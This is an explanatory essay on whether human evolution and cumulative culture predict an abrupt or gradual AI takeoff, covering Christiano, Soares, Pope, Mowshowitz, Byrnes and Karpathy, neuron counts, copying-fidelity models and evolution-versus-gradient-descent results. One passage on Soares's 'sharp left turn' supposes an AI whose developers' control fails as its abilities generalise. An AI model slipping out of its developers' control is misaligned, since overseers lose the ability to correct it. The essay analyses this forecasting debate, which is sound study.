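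Ngo grants that misspecification may not yet have affected the field as a whole. He points out that the same is true of failures to make AI systems pursue their developers' goals, which many researchers expect to get worse as systems become more general. He expects misspecified abilities to become a bigger problem for roughly the same reasons. Overall, he finds Christiano's argument plausible but "far from fully convincing".

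### Which premises hold up

The best-supported premise is that natural selection and AI developers optimize for different things. Yudkowsky doesn't dispute this, and it alone shows that the pace of human evolution can't simply be applied to AI.

Christiano's explanation of the human jump is less secure. It requires that evolution did not select for something that would have been useful much earlier, but culture may have been of little use to animals without other advanced abilities. A long breeding experiment could in principle distinguish these explanations, but anyone is unlikely to run one. The premise that developers optimize for usefulness holds better for the industry than for any single training run, since companies compete to sell useful systems but train them on whatever they can measure.

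Even if every premise were true, the argument would only remove most of the evidence that the human case seemed to provide for a discontinuity. It would not show that AI progress will be continuous. Christiano expects a gradual takeoff because he already thought AI would progress smoothly, as engineered technologies usually do. Someone who doubts that AI resembles those technologies could accept everything he says about evolution and remain undecided.

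The argument is also no reason to expect powerful AI to take longer to arrive. If selection did not favor intelligence for most of animal history, the hundreds of millions of years that evolution took to produce humans make the task look much harder than it is. In the table, direct selection reaches an ability of 27 at stage 3, while the neglected lineage does not pass 27 until stage 7.

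## Whether brains or culture made humans powerful

Yudkowsky treats human power as a property of human brains, but people achieve surprisingly little if nobody has taught them anything useful. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food at Cooper Creek, in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The Yandruwandha ate nardoo, a fern that is harmful unless prepared properly. The explorers also made flour from it but skipped some of the steps. They grew weaker while eating large amounts of it, and died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

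Joseph Henrich, a professor of human evolutionary biology at Harvard, uses cases like this in his book *The Secret of Our Success*. He thinks people survive mainly through cumulative culture, the knowledge and skills that each generation learns from the last and adds to. His interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast opens with the claim that raw IQ is not why humans succeeded.

If better brains made humans powerful, the human case is evidence that a modest improvement to a mind can bring an enormous gain, and AI developers might see similar leaps. If cumulative culture made humans powerful, the leap came from accumulated knowledge, which AI models can draw on from the start because developers train them on a vast amount of human writing.

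### Neurons, children and stone tools

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts the neurons in a brain by dissolving the tissue into a uniform soup of cell nuclei, staining the neurons' nuclei, and counting them in small samples. In 2009 she and her colleagues reported an average of 86 billion neurons in the brains of four men. Among primates, the number of neurons rises roughly in proportion to brain weight, and the human count is about what a primate brain of 1.5 kilograms should contain. Neurons are less densely packed in larger rodent brains, so a rodent would need a brain of about 35 kilograms to have as many. Herculano-Houzel puts the chimpanzee total at about 28 billion. In the cerebral cortex, which carries out much of the brain's planning and reasoning, she estimates 6 billion neurons for chimpanzees and 16 billion for humans.

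On these figures, the human brain looks like an ordinary primate brain made about three times larger. That supports the case for an abrupt takeoff, since a company can triple the computing power behind an AI model far faster than evolution tripled a brain. But a neuron count doesn't measure how the neurons are wired or what the extra ones achieved. Another team, using a different method, estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex, more than twice the human figure, yet pilot whales have no technology. The comparison isn't quite fair because they also have no hands, but a large number of neurons is clearly not enough to produce technology.

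In a 2007 study, the psychologist Esther Herrmann and her colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Ten tasks tested understanding of the physical world, such as finding a hidden reward or choosing the right tool. The other six tested social skills, such as following someone's gaze or copying a demonstrated solution. On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent right, and the orangutans 59 per cent. On the social tasks, the children got about 74 per cent right, the chimpanzees 36 and the orangutans 33.

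The results suggest that humans start life with a special talent for learning from other people, and that their wider abilities grow out of it. However, the children had spent two and a half years among talking adults, and the experimenters were human, which may have helped the children most on the social tasks. Human brains also keep developing for many years after that age, so equal scores then don't rule out a large difference in general ability later.

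The dates of stone tools give another way to compare the two explanations. The brain volumes in the table are rounded from the usual estimates.

| Years ago | Typical brain volume (cubic centimetres) | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million | 450 | Oldest known stone tools |
| 1.75 million | 800 | First handaxes |
| 500,000 | 1,200 | Handaxes, often better made |
| 300,000 | 1,400 | Flakes struck from carefully prepared stones |
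| 70,000 | 1,450 | Beads and engravings |
| Today | 1,350 | Computers and spacecraft |

Brains tripled in size while tools changed very slowly, and people went on making handaxes for more than a million years. Technology took off after brains had stopped growing. If bigger brains had quickly made humans more powerful, technology should have improved as brains grew. The delay makes more sense if knowledge had to build up first, though that may still have required large brains.

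*The Neurology of Culture* (2025) defends a third possibility, a change inside the brain. It points out that signs of a radical change in human behaviour appear from about 70,000 years ago, while skulls show no matching change, and it finds the usual cultural explanation unsatisfactory. Fossil skulls can't show whether the proposed change happened. However, archaeologists have found shell beads and worked pigments in Africa that are more than 100,000 years old, which suggests a slower build-up and leaves less need for a sudden change in the brain.

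### How accurate copying lets culture build up

Psychologists call the gradual accumulation of improvements the ratchet effect, after the device that lets a wheel turn forwards but not back. *Young children copy cumulative technological design in the absence of action information* reports that researchers regard this effect as one of the main differences between humans and apes such as chimpanzees and orangutans, which also have traditions.

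The biologists Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland built a computer model in 2012 to find out what makes culture accumulate. In the model, a group invents new skills, refines old ones, combines pairs of them, and loses some when learners fail to copy them. Small increases in copying accuracy, which they call fidelity, were enough to start culture accumulating. Refining and combining skills mattered less, and inventing new ones hardly mattered.

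A single chain of learners shows why. Suppose an inventor teaches a skill to one person, who teaches it to another, and so on, and each learner copies it correctly with probability p. The first learner has the skill with probability p, the second with probability p², and the third with probability p³. Counting the inventor, the expected number of people who have it is 1 + p + p² + p³ and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − p). That is 10 people when p is 90 per cent, 20 when it is 95 per cent, and 100 when it is 99 per cent, so halving the error rate doubles the expected number.

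The same formula limits how much a group can know. If each generation adds one skill and keeps each old one with probability p, the stock of skills stops growing once losses match additions, which happens at 10 skills when p is 90 per cent and at 20 when it is 95 per cent. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit Facilitates the Human Capacity for Cumulative Culture* makes the same point about real learners, who would have to reinvent large parts of every skill if they copied badly.

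But new ideas often combine old ones, so a group that knows more should also invent more. Suppose each generation adds new skills equal to 7 per cent of the existing stock. With 90 per cent fidelity, the stock shrinks by 3 per cent a generation. With 95 per cent, it grows by 2 per cent and doubles every 35 generations. A slight improvement in learning can therefore turn a dying culture into one that grows without limit, much as the last layer of uranium and graphite made the chain reaction in Fermi's reactor self-sustaining.

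Even if culture made humans powerful, AI takeoff could still be fast. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo infers from the doubling between 90 and 95 per cent that culture should become abruptly more useful as a species' other skills reduce its copying errors. He adds that if human brains grew to handle larger social groups, as the anthropologist Robin Dunbar has argued, culture might have become much more valuable for that reason too. Ngo thinks either explanation supports the idea that AI could improve quickly.

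Larger groups seem to help people keep and improve skills. A skill is harder to lose when several apprentices learn it than when each person teaches only one other. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* reviews experiments in which volunteers take turns to improve paper aeroplanes, handaxes or baskets and pass them on. The products are more likely to improve over successive generations of volunteers when the volunteers can teach or talk to each other, and when the groups are larger.

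The starting conditions also matter. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* describes a simulation in which brain size and social learning evolve together. When the simulated animals already learned from each other, larger brains and more social learning evolved under a wide range of conditions once copying fidelity passed 85 per cent. When the animals mostly learned alone, which is more realistic, the threshold rose to nearly 100 per cent. An animal gains little from copying well if its neighbours know nothing worth copying. The modellers say they may have exaggerated the effect by biasing the model against social learning, so the gap between the two thresholds is more informative than either number.

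Brains and culture also changed each other, because better learners made culture worth having and culture favoured better learners. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* suggests that genetic evolution may first have improved how faithfully people learned from one another, through language and joint attention (two individuals knowingly attending to the same thing). Later, people found ways to simplify what they taught and began to teach more deliberately. There may therefore be no clean answer to whether brains or culture made humans powerful.

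Olivier Morin, however, argues in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution* that a general capacity for faithful imitation is neither necessary nor sufficient for traditions to emerge. Pigeons improve their flight routes over successive generations, and *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators even in the absence of sophisticated communication or thought* reproduces the effect with simulated navigators that don't understand what they are doing. Quite simple minds can evidently accumulate some improvements. The formula for the chain is still correct, but it doesn't prove that humans crossed the threshold by copying more accurately.

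### Soares's sharp left turn

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, coined the term "sharp left turn" for this predicted change in AI training. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he expects some team eventually to train an AI that works well far outside the situations it trained on. It could then master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without special training in each, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineers. He expects the developers' control over the AI to fail at the same time.

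Soares replies to people who expect rivals with slightly weaker AIs to keep the strongest one in check. He writes that natural selection is the only process we have seen produce intelligence, and that several abilities improved much faster once humans appeared, such as how fast and high animals can fly and how much cargo they can carry. But people have outflown birds only in the last 250 years, since they built balloons and aeroplanes, and their brains are no better than those of people 50,000 years ago. His examples are therefore at least as much evidence for the power of accumulated knowledge as for the power of brains.

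He also has a reason that doesn't depend on humans. Many different kinds of training should teach an AI the same lessons about how to think accurately, because the same logic underlies all of them. An AI that started to learn these lessons would get better at everything at once. He doesn't mean that the AI would redesign itself, since humans pulled ahead of other animals without being able to do that.

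Soares reports an objection people have raised with him, that humans may have gained their advantage simply by inventing culture, and that nothing that starts inside our existing culture could gain a similar one over us. He chooses not to argue the point. Quintin Pope took it up the following year.

### Pope's explanation of the human jump

Before human culture, according to Pope, nearly everything an animal learned disappeared when it died. Its brain might make billions of small adjustments during its life, but it passed on only its genes, which selection changed slightly each generation. Culture let people pass on some of what they had learned, so learning could build up across generations at the speed at which brains learn.

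Pope estimates the difference in speed with cautious numbers. If a brain makes two adjustments a second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person's brain makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in the time that evolution makes one. If only one part in 10,000 of this learning permanently enters the culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than genes.

The calculation is crude, because an adjustment in one brain is very different from a genetic change in a whole species, and people spend much of their early lives learning things their parents could already do, such as walking and talking. But even if only one part in ten million of this learning were new and lasting, culture would still be about 120 times faster.

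Pope doubts that AI has any comparable waste to recover. Developers put most of their computing power into one large training run, rather than training millions of small models, deleting them all and then making one small change to the design. They do train each new model from scratch, but each also uses far more computing power than the one before. If every generation uses ten times as much as the last, all the earlier models together used a tenth, plus a hundredth and so on, or about 11 per cent of what the newest one uses. Even if developers could recover all of that, they would gain only 11 per cent, compared with the factor of a billion that Pope finds in evolution.

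He concludes that human evolution should play no part in forecasts of AI progress. He still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, either because AIs start to do most AI research or because they collect new data, for example by running biological experiments much faster than people can. But he expects either one to cause a smaller jump than culture did.

### Objections to Pope

Animals had ways to pass on what they learned long before humans did. Young chimpanzees learn to crack nuts by watching their mothers, and young beavers inherit their parents' dams. If preserving knowledge was so valuable, it is odd that only one lineage took off. A defender of Pope could answer that animals pass on a roughly fixed amount in these ways, so each generation gets the same head start but the gains don't build up. The chain model supports this, since a group that copies imperfectly can reach a limit and stay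 there.

But this answer means that preserving knowledge after death was only part of the change, and that something else raised the limit for humans. It may have been language or several improvements together, and nobody knows how sudden the change was. If one small addition was enough, it would resemble Yudkowsky's last gear, and an AI might lack a similar piece even though its developers already save everything they train.

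Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, disputes the claim that evolution provides no evidence about AI takeoff. He argues that if civilization had developed in small steps over millions of years, a gradual takeoff would look more likely, so the sudden rise that actually happened must make an abrupt one look at least somewhat more likely. Pope replied that culture would have caused the human jump whether or not intelligence tends to improve in jumps, so the jump is not evidence for either view.

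The calculation that limited Christiano's argument also applies here. Suppose we start with a 20 per cent chance that intelligence improves in jumps. If Pope's explanation made the human jump certain, that chance stays at 20 per cent. If it made the jump only 80 per cent likely, the chance rises to about 24 per cent. Mowshowitz is right that the human jump is still some evidence, but it is weak evidence if Pope has explained the jump correctly. The unanswered question about what lifted the ceiling is a better reason to doubt Pope, because it weakens the explanation itself.

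Mowshowitz also thinks that Pope's two remaining routes to a fast takeoff closely resemble culture, since AIs may learn to train other AIs better, as people learned to train other people better. If many fast copies of an AI could do research at a human level, he expects progress to speed up by orders of magnitude, even if AI takes over the work one role at a time. He imagines a takeoff lasting years at most, compared with decades for the information age and centuries for the industrial age. This argument does not depend on evolution. A role-by-role takeoff might also follow the trend closely enough to be continuous in Barnett's sense, however fast it was.

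Steven Byrnes, who studies the risks of brain-like AI, agrees with Pope that evolution differs too much from AI training to provide detailed lessons. But in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), he argues that Pope explains only part of cultural progress. People have to produce ideas and pass them on, but they also have to select the good ones and build on them, without any fixed end point. Byrnes accepts that language models are closer to humans than to other animals at passing on ideas, but he denied that the models available in January 2025 could do the rest to any significant degree.

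Byrnes asks us to imagine mathematicians who spend a month locked in a building with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data. A computer can do something similar with a proof assistant, a program that checks whether each step of a proof is valid. Human mathematicians were able to build their subject without one because they could judge whether an idea made sense, and their judgment improved with practice. Byrnes calls this ability discernment. He thinks it matters most in fields such as law, economics and military strategy, where no program can check the answer.

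People also keep the results. A scientist who realizes that a belief is wrong can drop it permanently, and the next textbook can leave it out. The models Byrnes had in mind could build on a new idea only within their context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once, or during training, which was still partly tied to what humans already knew.

Byrnes therefore rejects the idea that the human jump was a one-time gain from learning that had previously been wasted. He imagines a designer who made humans 100,000 years ago and is astonished by what they have done since. He is confident she would be even more astonished after another 100,000 years, because people are still producing, selecting and accumulating ideas. He expects AI to acquire this whole process at some point, probably over a couple of years instead of in one training run. His argument gives a better reason than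 brain size to expect AI to go far beyond human knowledge, but it leaves the speed uncertain.

### Models that start with human culture

Early hominids gained little from being good learners while there was hardly any culture to learn, and culture could not grow while there were few good learners. Language models avoid this difficulty because they have an enormous culture to learn from in their first training run. In the simulation of brains and social learning, this is like starting among animals that already learn from each other. Each improvement in human learning also enlarged the culture, but the culture available to language models changes little from one year to the next. A model that is slightly better at learning will absorb slightly more of it, so progress should be fairly smooth.

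This is a good argument about how AI reaches human level, but a weaker one about takeoff. Human writing can bring a model up to the limit of what people know. To go far beyond that, AIs have to add new knowledge, and then the stock of knowledge grows with their ability, as it did for humans. The argument also depends on models getting smoothly better at using what they have read, but a model might memorize every engineering textbook years before it could use them to design a working engine. Some skills hardly appear in writing, because people learn them by watching and practising.

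### Agents that keep and share what they learn

An AI agent is a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision. If developers let agents save what they learn and share it with each other, copying errors would almost disappear, because a computer can copy a file exactly. If p were 100 per cent, the chain of learners would be expected to continue indefinitely.

Exact copying also preserves mistakes, so the hard part is choosing what to keep. Byrnes warns that without people to judge the results, AI could produce a flood of nonsense, pointing to the misleading AI-made images that had begun to fill search results. The experiments with human volunteers suggest that understanding isn't always necessary, since people improved their products without knowing why the changes worked, as long as they copied the successful ones. Agents could likewise accumulate tricks for making programs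 run faster, because anyone can time a program. They would need much better judgment to accumulate sound legal or military advice.

A reader of Pope's essay asked whether training models to reason at length in text had revived the arrangement that Pope thought no sensible developer would choose. The model may work something out over many steps, but then training changes it once and the text is discarded. Another reader replied that training can use the reasoning itself as well as the final result, whereas evolution could never put what an animal had learned into its genes.

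Pope's reasoning suggests a way to estimate how much agents would gain by keeping what they learn. Suppose that a company uses as much computing power to run a model as to train it, and that the model could learn equally well from both. If the company saved everything the model learned, it would double the amount of learning, which is valuable but far less than a billionfold gain.

The estimate could be far too low if agents learn things from their work that no text contains, such as why an experiment failed. They could also share these lessons much faster than people can. If 10,000 agents each learned one useful thing in a day, each could have all 10,000 by the evening, while a person might need years to learn as much. The size of the jump would depend on how many of these lessons were new and correct, and on how well a single agent could use that many at once.

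If culture explains most of human success, tests of a single model could also miss the start of a takeoff. The explorers Burke and Wills starved despite having modern brains. Similarly, an isolated AI as clever as a person might achieve little, while thousands of slightly weaker ones that learned from each other could achieve a great deal. Forecasters would then have to measure how quickly a group of agents improves, including any notes and tools they share.

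## Whether training a neural network is more like evolution or engineering

Pope's explanation of the human jump relies on the claim that AI developers waste little of what a model learns in training. Much of the wider dispute also depends on what kind of process training is. If it resembles natural selection, the human lineage is a reasonable guide to what it might produce, but if it resembles ordinary engineering, the record of ships, bridges and telegraphs is a better guide.

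### The two processes part by part

| | Natural selection | Training a neural network | Designing a bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Genes, through copying errors and the mixing of parents' genes | Billions of weights, inside a structure that people wrote | Whatever the engineers decide to change |
| What guides each step | Which individuals leave more offspring | The slope of the loss for every weight | Calculation, tests and theory |
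| Who sets the goal | Nobody | Developers, through the loss and the training data | The client and the engineers |
| What carries over | Genes, and in some species culture | Weights, code, data and published research | Drawings, tools and published research |
| Who understands the result | Nobody, until biologists study it | Developers understand the training method well and the finished weights poorly | The engineers |

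Selection and training differ most in how much information guides each step. In a network with a billion weights, gradient descent calculates a separate slope for each weight, and calculating them all takes only a few times as long as running the network once. Finding the same slopes from the loss alone would mean changing one weight at a time and running the network a billion times. An animal's genes all share a single result, the number of offspring it leaves. Selection partly makes up for this by testing many animals at once and by mixing genes, which can separate a good gene from bad ones.

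Inheritance also works differently. An animal passes on a genome, from which its offspring must grow a brain. Steven Byrnes points out that the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, while the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, has more than 100 trillion synapses, which would hold 12,500 gigabytes at even one bit each. He later conceded that counting synapses overstates what a brain stores, since synapses in a perfectly regular grid would store nothing, but he still thinks people learn almost all their knowledge after birth. A trained network's weights contain its knowledge, so copying the weights copies all of it.

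Training therefore resembles engineering in its goals and record-keeping, but it resembles evolution in that nobody works out how the finished system does its job. How much each similarity matters depends on what is being forecast. Poor understanding makes new abilities more likely to surprise developers, while rich feedback affects how quickly they can improve a system once they know what they want.

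### When random mutation amounts to gradient descent

Selection and gradient descent look very different, but under certain conditions one turns into the other. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) studies the simplest way to train a network by mutation. At each step, the researchers add a small random number to every weight of a single network at once. If the loss doesn't rise, they keep the change. If it does, they keep the change with probability e^(−β × rise), where a larger β makes this less likely, and otherwise restore the old weights.

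They proved that as the mutations shrink toward zero, the weights follow gradient descent with random noise added. The learning rate is βσ²/2, where σ is the typical size of a mutation. Averaging many independent runs cancels out the noise and leaves ordinary gradient descent.

The strictest version keeps a mutation only if it doesn't raise the loss. In the earlier example, the network has a single weight that starts at 1 and should be 3. If σ is 0.01, about half of all mutations raise the weight, and the procedure keeps these. They raise it by 0.008 on average, so the average trial, counting the failures, raises it by 0.004. The first step of gradient descent raised the weight by 0.8, and the mutation procedure would need about 200 trials to move it that far. Both methods move the weight in the same direction, though the mutation procedure never calculates a slope. In this version the average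 step has the same length however steep the slope is, as in the variant that engineers call clipped gradient descent.

Whitelam and colleagues checked the proof on small networks that learned to reproduce a sine wave. With 90 weights, the average of 1,000 mutation runs closely matched gradient descent, apart from some discrepancy in the largest weights. The match was similar for a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights. When they made the mutations a thousand times bigger, the results no longer matched. With mutations of intermediate size, a network can still learn, but by a different path, and beyond some mutation size it stops learning.

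The result covers only a single network, not a population. The loss depends only on that network's weights, whereas an animal's fitness also depends on its rivals, its predators and the climate. Whitelam and colleagues say that more complicated schemes, in which networks exchange information or mutations change a network's structure, do not reduce to simple gradient descent.

The proof also matches the two paths only after rescaling time. In a network with a million weights, each mutation is a random move of length about 1,000σ, but the average progress down the slope is only about 0.4σ, or 1/2,500 of that length. Mutation would follow the same route far more slowly, which matters because takeoff forecasts are largely about speed.

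*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) links the two processes more broadly. The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970, describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Suppose half a population scores 1 on some trait and leaves 0.9 times the average number of offspring, while the other half scores 3 and leaves 1.1 times the average. If offspring exactly resemble their parents, high scorers make up 55 per cent of the next generation, and the average score rises from 2 to 2.1. The equation gives the same increase of 0.1 by multiplying the variance of the trait (1) by the slope of fitness against the trait (0.1).

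Gradient descent also multiplies a slope by a second quantity, the step size. Frank's general formula is Δθ = Mf + b + ξ, where Δθ is the change, f is the slope, M is the variance or the step size, b covers other systematic influences such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is noise.

Despite this likeness, engineers can choose the step size in training, whereas in evolution it depends on how much the population varies. If the scores in the example were 1.5 and 2.5, with the same slope, the variance would be 0.25 and the average would rise by only 0.025. Strong selection reduces variation in this way, and Frank notes that mutation may take a long time to restore it.

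Frank calls his law "simply a notational partition of change", so no experiment could refute it. The law also covers Newton's method, a way of finding a formula's maximum or minimum, and Bayesian updating, a rule for revising beliefs based on evidence. The fact that gradient descent fits the law is therefore no reason to expect it to produce what evolution produced.

Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, objects to both earlier results. He calls Whitelam and colleagues' result "scientifically inert" for biologists because its rule for accepting mutations comes from physics, and he calls Frank's law "taxonomic rather than generative". His own derivation starts with a large asexual population and follows a small group within it. Mutation adds variation every generation, and any of this variation that doesn't widen the spread of genes within the group must appear as random drift in the group's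 average. He proves that several standard training methods faithfully simulate evolution when noise of exactly that size is added. Adam, a very widely used method, does so only after a change to its momentum term. The proof doesn't cover species that reproduce sexually, such as humans.

These results are good evidence that selection and gradient descent have something in common as searches. They also lend some support to Tristan M's argument that a sudden gain from many small steps requires a steep slope. But they don't show where the steep slopes are, or that the path to general intelligence has one.

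### Training as a lifetime of learning

Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, thinks the usual comparison pairs the wrong processes. He says the comparison would require three things of general AI, meaning AI that can learn to do more or less any intellectual work. People would write an outer algorithm that searches for an inner one. The search would do the real design work, so the people who wrote it couldn't explain how the inner algorithm works or even how it learns. The inner algorithm would be intelligent by itself, without the outer one running. Byrnes expects developers to meet at most two of these conditions.

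He prefers to compare the human genome to the code that developers write, a person's lifetime of learning to training, and an adult to the trained model. On this view, the engineers who write the code take the place of evolution, and human evolution corresponds to the whole history of AI research rather than to a single training run.

He argues partly from precedent. The Wright brothers borrowed ideas from soaring birds, but they didn't develop their aircraft by breeding successive generations of them. People had also invented every well-known learning algorithm themselves. He thinks this is because automated search suits algorithms that take little compute to run and are too intricate for people to write. A program that recognises trucks can label thousands of pictures a second, and it must capture many details of what trucks look like. A learning algorithm may take weeks to run on a supercomputer,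 but it works by a few simple principles.

Slow tests limit what a search can discover. If an algorithm has to run for a month before anyone can judge it, and each run shows only whether the latest change helped, the search gains one bit of information a month, or 120 bits in ten years. Many runs at once would help, but programmers who had waited that long would surely also study the results and think about what to try next, which would make the process resemble engineering.

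Byrnes adds that an algorithm nobody understands will run slowly. A network built to multiply matrices could learn to sort a list, but ordinary sorting code would be far faster. One commenter expected the slowdown to be well under tenfold, because developers can choose a network whose operations suit their chips.

### Automated search and the bitter lesson

Another commenter accused Byrnes of ignoring "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Richard Sutton. Sutton argued that general methods that use growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. If that pattern holds, hand-written learning algorithms might eventually lose to algorithms found by search, just as hand-written rules for judging chess positions lost to learned ones.

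The commenter also named searches that had already found learning algorithms. AutoML-Zero, a 2020 Google project, evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations and found small neural networks trained by gradient descent, though on very simple image tasks. In a 2021 study by John Co-Reyes and colleagues, an automated search rediscovered temporal difference learning, in which a program corrects each prediction by comparing it with a later one based on more information.

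Byrnes replied that Co-Reyes and colleagues had searched among at most 2^104 possibilities. Picking one of them takes only 104 bits, as much as 13 characters of plain text. The researchers knew about temporal difference learning and had made sure that their search could express it. A programmer would still have to write perhaps thousands of lines of code to use the result.

Byrnes reads Sutton as advising people not to write facts about the world into programs, such as the value of a queen in chess. The methods that Sutton praises are human inventions, and so is the transformer, the 2017 network design behind modern language models. This is a reasonable account of the record up to 2021. It doesn't show that people will keep inventing the methods, because Byrnes's explanation rests on cost, and the cost of computing keeps falling. One commenter inferred from the weak results of automated search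 that building general AI this way would take about 10^33 operations instead of 10^28. Needing a hundred thousand times as much computation would make this route much slower but wouldn't rule it out.

### Karpathy on pretraining

Byrnes had another reason to doubt that a search would produce a good learner. If a model already knows what a biology textbook says, it gains little in training from being able to learn from the textbook. Evolution avoided this problem because the genome is too small to hold such knowledge. However, GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, an ability that gradient descent had produced without anyone programming it. Byrnes replied that such a model can't keep extending its knowledge, if only because its context window is limited.

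The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI, gave a mixed account of how training compares to evolution in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He says that AI companies aren't building animals, because they don't train by evolution. A zebra can run a few minutes after birth because evolution built in the abilities it needs. Language models instead begin by imitating documents from the internet, and Karpathy compares the result to ghosts.

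Yet Karpathy also calls pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, "crappy evolution". He means that it is the practical way to reach a starting point from which other kinds of training can work. Patel objected that evolution supplies an algorithm for acquiring knowledge, while pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy answered that pretraining does both, because the model absorbs facts and also develops internal machinery for solving problems and learning from its prompt. He thinks the facts may get in the way, and he would like researchers to remove many of them while keeping the machinery.

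Patel used Meta's Llama 3 model to illustrate the gap between learning in training and learning from a prompt. He estimated that its weights store about 0.07 bits for each token, or piece of a word, that it reads in training. When it reads a prompt, its working memory grows by about 320 kilobytes per token, some 35 million times as much. Storage isn't the same as understanding, but the figures help explain why models often handle a chapter in the prompt better than a book they saw in training.

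If Karpathy is right about the machinery, gradient descent has already done some of the work that Byrnes assigned to engineers. That would make training more like evolution than Byrnes allows, although what a model learns from a prompt disappears unless somebody saves it. Karpathy doesn't infer an abrupt takeoff from this. He expects economic growth to stay at roughly 2 per cent a year, its rate over the past two and a half centuries, as general AI arrives.

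### Where machine learning departs from other technologies

Even people who regard training as engineering may doubt that it is ordinary engineering. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo gives three reasons why AI Impacts' record of technologies may be a poor guide to AI. All three follow from the fact that optimisers such as gradient descent do most of the designing, while people's input is high-level.

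One reason is that machine learning directly uses enormous amounts of computing, which keeps getting cheaper, whereas bridge builders never had steel whose price halved every few years. Ngo suggests comparing AI with fields that depend on a similar input, such as DNA sequencing. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $9 million in 2007 to about $10,000 in 2011. Biologists could then attempt studies that nobody could afford before, but new medicines did not arrive hundreds of times faster, because trials and approvals took as long as ever. This suggests that a cheap input causes a jump only in fields with few other constraints, and AI research may or may not be one of them.

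Another reason is that neural networks are opaque, which makes Ngo think that developers may overlook important ideas. A bridge engineer can use a theory of loads to explain a weak joint, but AI developers often can't tell which weights produced a poor answer.

Ngo's remaining reason is what he calls capabilities misspecification. Developers who want a model to have good judgment have no numerical target to train it on that is comparable to an engineer's requirement that a bridge carry 40 tonnes.

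Ngo drew only a modest conclusion from these reasons to trust the technological record less. He noted that the takeoff Christiano expects is itself much faster than in any mainstream view. He thought it would be more useful to class both Christiano and Yudkowsky as expecting a fast takeoff, and to compare them with Hanson, who thinks AI will move the economy to a steeper exponential curve.

### When a language model proposes the mutations

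Recent systems, such as AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, combine the two processes. A person gives AlphaEvolve a program to improve and a second program that scores the results. AlphaEvolve puts some of the best versions found so far in a prompt, and Gemini language models propose changes to the code. The scoring program tests each new version, and the good ones join the pool that AlphaEvolve draws from next time.

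Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best earlier method for such matrices, which follows from Volker Strassen's 1969 work, needed 49. AlphaEvolve also sped up one calculation used in training Gemini by 23 per cent, which cut total training time by about 1 per cent.

Systems that use language models to evolve programs take the pool of candidates, selection by score and inheritance with changes from evolution, but their variation comes from models trained on a great deal of human code. The models' proposals therefore draw on what programmers already know. The models can also change several parts of a program together, skipping an intermediate stage that would score badly. Natural selection can't do that, which is how Yudkowsky explains why wheels are rare in nature. People set the goal, and programmers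 can read the resulting code.

AlphaEvolve weakens Byrnes's argument about efficiency, because its discoveries are ordinary programs that run at full speed. His argument about the computing that search requires holds up better. A program can score a matrix calculation quickly, but testing a new learning algorithm at full scale may take months of computing. Researchers can test it on a small model first, though the gains sometimes disappear in larger models. So far, AlphaEvolve's reported contribution to AI training is an improved part of a human design, which Byrnes had expected automated search to provide.

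AI systems can also do some of the engineering themselves. An AI agent might form a hypothesis, write the code for an experiment, run it and decide what to try next, and AI companies have given their models a growing share of such work. Byrnes compares engineers to evolution, and in that comparison an AI that does this work would be like a brain that sped up its own evolution. Neither human evolution nor bridge building includes anything like that. Computers that help engineers design better computers are a closer precedent, but people still chose the designs.

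### An abrupt takeoff without the evolution comparison

Someone can give up the comparison with evolution and still expect abrupt progress. In *Foom & Doom 1*, for example, Byrnes (2025) expects engineers to design general AI, but thinks it will probably go from seeming irrelevant to far exceeding human ability within two years, possibly within a single training run.

Byrnes bases his forecast on the human brain. He thinks the cortex is roughly one learning algorithm repeated in about 100 million similar units. The instructions for growing it fit in a small genome, and few of them changed after the split from chimpanzees. The same design then supported farming, science and rocketry. Byrnes concludes that a fairly simple algorithm for general intelligence exists and that researchers haven't found it. He uses the comparison with chimpanzees as evidence of how simple the algorithm is, but doesn't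 infer a timeline from evolution.

Byrnes believes that language models lack this algorithm and will never reach superhuman general ability, a premise he doesn't defend in the essay. Once researchers have a version of the algorithm that does anything impressive, he guesses that going far beyond human ability will take 0 to 30 person-years of work. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario by other forecasters in which crossing the same gap takes millions of person-years, supplied mostly by AI. Takeoff in Byrnes's scenario is abrupt because the remaining work is easy, so it doesn't require AI to improve itself. He also guesses that one consumer graphics card would be enough to train such a system.

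Byrnes concedes that the record of technology counts against him, since sudden breakthroughs are rare where large profits are available. He offers a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin. He also points out that nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, despite a million-dollar prize, and that the eventual proof might still be short.

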